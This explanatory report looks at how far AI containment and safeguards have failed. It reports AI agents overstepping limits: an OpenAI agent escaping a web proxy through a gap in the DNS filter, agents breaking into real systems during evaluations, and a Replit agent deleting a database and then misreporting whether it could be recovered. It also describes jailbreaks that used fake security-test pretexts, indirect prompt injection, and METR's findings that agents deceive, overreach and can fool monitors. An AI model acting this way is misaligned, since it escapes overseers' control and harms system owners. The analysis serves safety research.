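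The 20 September incident occurred in training, where an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but a proxy (a program that checks outgoing requests) blocked it. The agent then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to exchange text with the chatbot. It first sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. Fourteen of these included clues from its task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the web.

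This case was partly a misconfiguration, because OpenAI had not set up the filter properly, which left a gap. But "defeated" describes it better, because there was a barrier, part of it worked, and the agent got out only by searching for a part that did not. Like the bill on Lampson's list, DNS carried a message while doing another job.

Monitoring worked this time, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Because the run continued, staff were unsure whether it ought to have been stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but it was right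 that monitoring would detect a breach.

OpenAI says its training already penalized this behavior. The company abandoned the model and added controls at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

The evidence for an escape attributed to Claude Mythos Preview in April is weaker. A reader of thezvi, a newsletter about AI, wrote in a comment that Mythos escaped its sandbox and emailed an Anthropic researcher. The reader did not describe the sandbox or say whether the testers had asked the model to try to get out. If they had, the escape would still be evidence of a weak sandbox, but not of a model ignoring its instructions.

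### The cases compared

| Case | Barrier meant to hold | What happened to it | Safeguards off | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's tests, from April | Isolation from the internet | Absent | Misuse classifiers and monitoring | Anthropic, on 23–24 July, about three months after the earliest incident | Break-ins at three organizations; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
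| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Isolation from the internet | Absent | Some safeguards reduced | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Break-in at one real website |
| Gemini test, May | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Access to three companies' systems |
| AISI's tests, July | None towards the internet; virtual machines around AISI's own systems | Never intended towards the internet; virtual machines not tested | Cyber classifiers | AISI's security team, after three days | Deception of real people; no lasting harm found |
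| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Sandbox | Defeated, according to a reader's comment | Not reported | Not reported; the model emailed a researcher | None reported |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Sandbox limits on outside access | Defeated | None reported | OpenAI, which closed the entry quickly | Results made public against instructions |
| Medicare portal, June | The portal's own access controls; OpenAI allowed internet use | Portal's controls defeated; network barrier never intended | Usual safeguards of public models | OpenAI, within about eight weeks | Non-public files read; no patient records, as far as known |
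| OpenAI training run, September | Web proxy and DNS filter | Proxy held; DNS filter defeated through a gap | None reported; automatic stop failed | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | None reported |

### Three shared conditions

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, covers the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's tests. It finds the same three conditions in all of them: developers or testers had disabled some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. Classifiers might have blocked a harmful action, and a live monitor might have allowed staff to stop it. Without a path to the internet, the action would have stayed inside the test. Any one of these safeguards could therefore have made up for the lack of the other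 two.

Later evidence complicates the condition about monitoring, because OpenAI's staff received alerts before the Hugging Face breach and during the September incident. The alerts did not lead anyone to stop the run in time in either case.

The three conditions don't make an incident inevitable either. All of AISI's 122 runs had internet access and no purpose-built live monitoring, yet most stayed within bounds. IST examined only cases that had gone wrong, so its comparison cannot show how much each condition adds to the risk.

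IST also rated the incidents Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control over AI, which runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). An incident reaches Level 2 if it moves from a test environment into a production environment and several pieces of evidence point to the same warning sign. In these cases the sign was "unauthorized resource acquisition", meaning that agents obtained access or other resources without authorization. IST was most concerned by AISI's case because it also involved deception and manipulation.

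IST supports the rating by saying that the incidents "manifested in deployment, not just in testing". That is true of the victims' systems, which were in everyday use, but the agents were all in evaluations. The Level 2 rating therefore does not mean that a product's safeguards failed. IST also undercounts AISI's cases. It lists 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, while AISI's report lists 19, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The difference does not affect the rating.

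Anthropic's three incidents and one of OpenAI's occurred in the same misconfigured environment, and they came to light within days of each other because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. This partly explains why such incidents appeared at two labs. IST asked whether their appearance at both meant that the labs' models had crossed a shared threshold of capability, which is also possible.

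### What came out from September to December

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed this activity by its agents. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for disclosing such behavior, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

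The largest claim came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. The same article mentions that in October the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file from a sandboxed test to a server in Beijing. The article does not say whether the upload succeeded, so the barrier may have held.

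Inc. Russia reports that the California complaint also names incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software. It says that OpenAI notified dozens of organizations and that most of the incidents had not been public before. So nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell, for most of the 80, whether an agent broke a barrier or there was no barrier to break. Some may also share a cause, as the incidents in Irregular's environment did.

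## Have safeguards failed in systems already in use?

Safeguards have failed in deployment as well as in tests. Users sometimes get around a model's safeguards against misuse through prompts. Outsiders sometimes hide instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read. An agent also sometimes does what its user told it not to do, even when nobody is attacking it.

Containment can help with only some of these problems, because whoever sets up the system chooses its limits. A company that runs an agent can limit what it can reach, which may protect the company from hidden instructions and the agent's mistakes. If the person running the agent is the attacker, he will connect it to whatever he wants to attack, and the developer has to rely on refusals, filters and monitoring to stop him.

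### Users who get past misuse safeguards

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

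Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by pretending to work for security firms running defensive tests, and by giving Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times performing several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

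The refusals therefore failed, but monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Some break-ins had already succeeded by then, and Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse. Claude's unreliability gave the victims some accidental protection. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

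Most of this account rests on Anthropic's word. Its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that outside investigators could compare with a victim's logs. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The basic claim is believable because a company has little to gain from inventing a misuse of its own product, but the details are less certain. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It could see only what the group did through Claude, so it may have missed work people did by other means. Anthropic also uses the case to argue that defenders need AI systems like Claude, and the most dramatic figures help that argument.

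Outsiders have documented a cruder case much better. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS, a malware research group, recovered over 1,000 sessions in which one attacker ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the server's owner, who knew the researchers, spotted the intrusion and gave them the attacker's entire working folder. The logs contain his prompts, the agents' actions and the models' reasoning, so the evidence does not depend on what either AI company chose to publish.

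Claude objected to the attacker's requests nine times and Codex once. He overcame these objections with much the same pretext GTG-1002 had used, falsely claiming to be running an authorized security exercise. His prompts were vague and full of typos, and Claude filled in most of what he left out. SlashGear reports no evidence that he made any money. He found a bitcoin wallet holding about $4 million on one of the machines, but ordinary encryption on the file containing the keys kept him from spending it.

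Neither case was strictly a containment failure, because Claude didn't escape from anything. The attackers supplied its tools, and it reached the systems they wanted it to. The victims' own access controls did fail, as the Medicare portal's had, but those controls exist to keep out any intruder. A stronger sandbox around Claude would not have helped, because the attackers decided what to put inside it.

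### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that reads email or web pages may mistake text it finds there for instructions from its user. Attackers can exploit this by planting such text, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, showed that an attacker could send a ChatGPT user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked ChatGPT for help with the inbox, ChatGPT could follow those instructions and send private data to the attacker.

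Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Babo told OpenAI about the flaw in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. But this was a researcher's demonstration, so it doesn't show that a criminal used the flaw or that any customer lost data.

This case did involve containment. Babo and two colleagues had found a similar flaw earlier, and OpenAI had responded by restricting which web addresses ChatGPT could open. That restriction applied regardless of what ChatGPT had read or was trying to do, which makes it a containment measure. Babo's new method sent data out without breaking the restriction. Lampson had warned in 1973 that a designer might close every known channel and still miss one. The problem is hard to avoid in an assistant that can read private mail and open web pages,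 because it has both the data and a possible way to send it out.

People are also planting such instructions on real websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes evidence from the security company Forcepoint and from Google, which used a collection of two to three billion web pages a month. Criminals also sell tools for doing this, some for about $150 a month, according to research published in July 2026 by the security company Proofpoint. But eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* notes that several of the techniques were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

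Some attempts to steer other people's agents come from companies rather than criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said in December that it would stop. A planted instruction proves only an attempt, so documenting a failed safeguard also requires a record of an agent obeying the instruction.

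### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the customer, Jason Lemkin, had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand.

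The evidence for the deletion is good because the customer and the company agree that it happened. Lemkin published screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database. Masad called this "unacceptable" and offered a refund.

It is much less clear why the agent did it. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment". News stories repeated these phrases, but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is not a record of what caused it. This agent had also just given Lemkin false information about recovering his data, and he could not tell whether it had made up the answer or did not know the recovery options.

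Here containment was missing, much as it was in Irregular's test environment. The code freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the system stopped the agent from changing live data while it did development work. Replit's main fix was to separate development and production databases automatically, which limits the damage an agent can do even if it ignores instructions. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Masad as saying that staff began rolling out changes that weekend, so the missing barrier was evidently not hard to build.

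An agent can also cause harm by giving a person bad advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed its incorrect advice, exposing a large amount of company data to unauthorized engineers for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the second-highest severity rating, but denied that anyone had mishandled user data. Most of the details come from The Information, the news outlet that first reported the story.

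A person with access to the data acted on what Meta's agent wrote, so the agent did not need access itself. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that the same could happen with an oracle that could only answer questions. Tighter limits on which files the agent could open would have made no difference. Software that required a person to approve each reply might have helped, but only if that person had noticed that the advice was wrong.

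### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents before the public does, often with more access than a customer would give them. METR studied this use in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. As part of this study, METR collected incidents in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. The collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases, and METR is still adding to it.

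Not all of the 44 are deployment failures. METR took 18 from its own tests of the companies' models. Another 24 came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Anthropic had described 21 of them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, and OpenAI had described the other three in a blog post. Companies taking part in the study supplied the last two of the 44 anonymously. METR left out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

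The total does not measure how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and kept only the most interesting ones. Anthropic's large share of the public cases may mean only that it publishes more about its models. METR also warns that the companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). It found both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents of similar severity. The same model was involved in seven of the incidents, so those rankings are less reliable than the counts. METR lists breaking out of a sandbox as an example of overreach, but its totals do not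 separate containment failures from other kinds.

No agent in the collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident "if applied". That condition is important because monitoring at AISI and OpenAI had gaps.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

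METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. Its use of the word "motive" did not mean that it had found agents seeking power. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most advanced models can't keep such notes private, because they can do hard tasks only by writing out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. METR therefore thinks it would be very hard for current models to do what its researcher did. This holds only as long as models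 need to reason in readable text and companies check that text.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a partial test of METR's conclusions, although those agents were in an evaluation. OpenAI was slow to notice them but could stop the runs once its staff investigated, roughly as METR would have predicted. The failed repair of Artifactory in early July is less reassuring. It was probably not the kind of determined effort METR had in mind, because the responders did not know how far the problem went, but a company cannot make a shutdown a high priority until the right people know one is needed.

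### Where safeguards held

Developers detect and stop a good deal of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. Only one case, an attempt to train another model on Claude's answers (distillation), involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This may be because those models have better safeguards or because fewer people had access to them.

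Anthropic has also analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. These bans show that detection often works, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards prevent harm. Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, so some had evidently got useful work out of Claude before they were banned. A banned user can also switch to another company's model.

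The broadest source is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. Tricking a model into giving harmful answers has become more difficult, but users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as GTG-1002 did. A November 2025 update to the previous edition found that misuse safeguards had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks, according to a summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. The break-ins at 14 companies suggest that unsophisticated attacks can also succeed.

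Bengio and colleagues consider agents a greater risk than systems that only answer questions, because people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's mistake does harm. They find that current techniques reduce failures, but not by enough for many high-stakes uses. Developers can make any system more robust by layering safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues expect some incidents anyway, so they also stress the ability to recover. Lemkin, for example, got his data back even though his instructions to the agent had failed.

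Their evidence ends in December 2025, before METR's study and the test incidents of 2026. At that point they judged that AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, which they define as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. METR's later finding is more worrying but consistent with this judgment. METR thought that agents could start a small rogue deployment, but that a company determined to shut it down would succeed.

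## How often do safeguards fail, and what do the counts leave out?

The cases described so far come from people who looked for failures and reported the ones they found. To learn how often safeguards fail, we also need to know how many times they could have failed but didn't. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong post about agents that secretly work against their users, suggests going through transcripts of real use and calculating the share in which the agent misbehaved. Outsiders can rarely do this because the AI companies hold the transcripts.

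Two of the investigations in the summer of 2026 published both numbers, so their rates are easy to calculate but much harder to interpret.

### Two rates

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems over an internet connection left open by mistake. That is about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so counting those four as one incident gives three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs.

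BTW Media, a trade site, warned against calculating a failure rate from the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, since they differed in model, configuration and opportunity. The differences in opportunity are probably the most serious problem. Claude could break into a real company only if its machine was online. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but does not report how many had a working connection. If only 600 had one, the rate among those would be one in 100.

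The failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. That rate is lower because the search added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because the safeguards had improved.

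A measured rate can also overstate how often safeguards fail. Anthropic deliberately misconfigured a simulated exercise so that the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. These figures estimate what a model does when the barrier is missing and there is no permitted solution. They are uncertain even for that purpose, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

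AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, chance could have shifted this rate considerably. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test.

Failure rates also differed widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Only one of the ten affected runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5. That gives failure rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no failures in the 44 runs of the other five models. The 8% average doesn't match any model's rate, and it would have been higher if AISI had tested Mythos 5 more often.

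The combined rate for the two investigations, 16 affected runs in 141,128 or about one in 8,800, is meaningless because their tests and counting methods differed. Anthropic ran many kinds of exercise that it thought were offline, whereas AISI ran one hard challenge and gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's six affected runs were successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic also contributed more than 99.9% of the runs, so the combined rate would mostly reflect how many transcripts it had decided to review.

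### What a clean record shows

A sandbox that has held in all *n* runs may have a failure rate of zero, or it may fail occasionally and *n* may be too small to show it. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

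So 300 clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 23,500, a developer would need some 70,500 clean runs. The 44 clean runs in AISI's test allow a rate of up to about 7%, and that treats five models as if they were one. Each of the five had about nine runs on average, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate of 28%. (For numbers this small the exact formula is better, since 3/9 would give 33%.)

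The rule also shows that a quick check of a repair establishes little. On 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, three attempts to escape through the rebuilt package service failed. Three failures in a row would not be surprising even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success.

### From one run to a million

Even a low failure rate can produce regular failures. At one in 23,500, about 43 of every million runs would be affected. An evaluation with 20,000 agents would have a 57% chance of at least one affected run, and Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments in July.

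This arithmetic works only if the new runs resemble the old ones. At the same rate, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would contain more than 20,000 break-ins, but Anthropic found seven. The search may have missed some, but it is very unlikely to have missed 20,000. The figure of 43 is therefore a reasonable guess for a million more cybersecurity exercises of the same kind, run with the same mistake in the same environment. It is of little use for estimating break-ins across a million ordinary customer requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

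The rule of three and the estimated 57% chance also assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share an environment may not be. All seven of Anthropic's affected runs used Irregular's misconfigured exercises, so they are closer to one setup failure observed seven times than to seven separate failures.

The problem is worse when agents communicate. In the Hugging Face attack, every agent that read the board could learn what another had discovered. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Statisticians account for such links by calculating an effective sample size, which for *m* runs is *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how strongly the outcomes are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the 1,200 or so agents on the board, even a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective sample size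 of about ten. Nobody has measured ρ for these agents, but it was surely not close to zero, because more than 90% of those that had been on the board for four hours made the same unusual decision.

AISI's interval of 4.5% to 14% is also too narrow because some of its agents reused one another's work. AISI says the 19 actions it catalogued clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents.

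Agents also adapt. A sandbox might hold for 10,000 runs only because no agent tries the one open route. If an agent then finds that route and leaves a note about it, the next hundred runs may all escape, which no one could have predicted from the 10,000 clean runs. Switching to a new model can have the same effect, even without a note.

### The 698 incidents

Most collections of incidents have no denominator. The largest careful collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts between October 2025 and March 2026 in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users do not share.

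Their keywords returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9, and the 895 reports that scored at least 5 counted as credible. Many described the same event, and merging these left 698 incidents.

The number is better supported than most because the researchers checked the scoring. Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly more than they had agreed with each other. This shows that Claude reads a post much as an expert would, but not that the post is true. The researchers looked into the background in only some cases.

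The definition that the 698 incidents meet is also rather loose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include "scheming-related" behavior, which may be covert or misaligned without being both. Most of the incidents, 516 (74%), received a 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that scheming-related behavior is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behavior minor or the report's credibility in some doubt. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post shaming a programmer who had rejected its code.

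Few of the examples in the paper involve containment. In one that does, OpenAI's Codex was running in a read-only sandbox, noted this restriction in its reasoning, and then gave itself permission to write a file. A more typical example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which told a user for months that human teams were reviewing his suggestions, when no such teams existed. That is a serious fault, but no barrier failed, so it is a misreading to cite all 698 of the paper's cases as "escapes".

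Journalists mostly reported the growth in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7 times, so more talk about the subject cannot easily explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents could, since several popular coding agents came out during those months. If five times as many people were running agents, the same rate of misbehavior would produce about five times as many reports. The researchers acknowledge this and say they would need the total number of interactions to settle it. Bordoloi, a columnist, complained that the report relied more on its language than on its data. That is a fair criticism of a word like "scheming", but less fair given that the paper lists its own limitations.

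Public incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take many or all of their cases from news stories, so they favour novel or upsetting events, and an entry may appear weeks or months after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. METR's collection has only 44 incidents. Each collection defines an incident differently, so the totals can't be compared as estimates of the same quantity.

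### Where "tens of thousands" came from

On 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This is the largest number in circulation, but it comes from unnamed sources. None of the OpenAI statements she quotes mentions it, and she does not say how many of the incidents belong to each company.

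An incident here means that a model took steps "outside evaluators would consider problematic". Examples include escaping a sandbox, setting up a message board, self-prompting and trying to get around a monitor. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone.

Mills points out that the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so a small percentage can mean tens of thousands of runs. Her example is Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 670,000 runs would produce about 10,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task without escaping, which makes 1.5% a poor guide to how often it would try in other situations.

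The number lost these qualifications as it spread. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, published the same day, Marcus (2026) called incidents under investigation a "toll", though he quoted the line about harm and reasonably asked about the incidents that "most" leaves out. The headline of Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) attributes the figure to the companies, while the article itself correctly credits Axios. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* also rely on Axios, so these four articles and the Axios report amount to one source for the number.

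That report may well be accurate, because a count with such a low threshold should be large. It is also consistent with Anthropic finding no fifth break-in among 481 million transcripts, if nearly all of Anthropic's share of the incidents are milder than a break-in. But the report cannot support a claim that tens of thousands of barriers failed.

### Missing cases and inflated ones

Some failures are never counted because nobody notices them. Anthropic tried to contact the victims of its first three incidents, and neither of the two organizations it reached had detected anything. IST suggests that Hugging Face was unusual in this respect because it used AI in its defences, and that organizations with weaker defences could have suffered more damage. Outsiders have also found activity that OpenAI had not made public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more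 than first thought*, Reuters used reports from six independent investigators to identify ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another.

Searching the transcripts can still miss incidents, because AI systems do most of the reading and make mistakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the set, because they also treated the model's insistence that it was in a simulation as true. The same reasoning that leads a model to attack may therefore keep the attack out of the counts. The search of 481 million transcripts did find all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but nobody can run the same check on unknown incidents.

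Other failures are discovered but disclosed late or never. OpenAI told ITPro in September that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, so each company was deciding for itself what to publish. Late detection also makes failures seem more recent than they are. The public learned of Anthropic's four incidents between July and September, but they go back to January, and AISI is still auditing its older tests. A chart of failures by announcement date would show almost none in the spring and a sudden rise in the summer, partly because people had started looking.

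Counts can also be too high. One event may produce dozens of posts and articles, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to merge reports and check 14 viral stories individually. Counts also mix minor events with serious ones. OpenAI's review, for example, covers spam-like posts on wikis as well as break-ins. People also disagree about which events to count. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI did not regard its agents' activity on US government websites as breaches, but Anews reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took the same disclosure as evidence of "dozens" of cases of unauthorized access.

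There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different kinds of event. Duplicates, failed attempts and provoked misbehavior mostly add mild cases. The missing cases, which include break-ins the victim did not notice, may be of any severity. The published totals could therefore far overstate the number of broken barriers and still leave out some of the worst failures.

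## What do the impossibility proofs establish?

People who think nobody could ever guarantee containment usually rely on mathematical proofs, most of which go back to a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The central proofs are correct, but they show only that no method can judge every program correctly, which does not rule out secure containment.

### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to finish, runs forever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might still stop tomorrow.

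Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose someone had written such a procedure, a program called Halts that reads the text of any program and an input, and always answers yes or no. They could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping at once if it is no.

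Now she runs Contrary on its own text. Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction is wrong, so nobody can write a program that does what Halts is supposed to do.

The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means no single procedure can answer it correctly in finite time for every case. Many individual cases are still easy, like the program that counts to ten. A procedure can also be right about a very large class of programs and answer "don't know" about the rest.

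### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician H. G. Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program answers every addition problem correctly. Some program does, and we can call it Adder. For any program X, we can write a new program that first runs X and then, if X stops, behaves exactly like Adder. The new program adds correctly if X stops and never answers if X runs forever. Anyone who could detect correct addition in every program could therefore solve the halting problem.

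Rice's theorem extends the same argument to any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack. "Never harms anyone" looks like such a property, which is why the theorem appears so often in arguments about AI.

The theorem covers only a program's behavior, though. It is easy to check whether a program's text is longer than 100 lines or contains an instruction to open a network connection. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out this condition when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) is undecidable. Their main proof does not depend on the omission, but the condition matters in practice because many safeguards check the text of a program or a request.

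### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input, D, and acts on the world according to its output. To give containment its best chance, they assume people have already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies as code. They split the task into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D would harm humans, and must do so without harming anyone itself. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns yes and allows it if Harm returns no.

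They prove that nobody can write Harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer would reveal whether T stops, and this would work for every T and I. But Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

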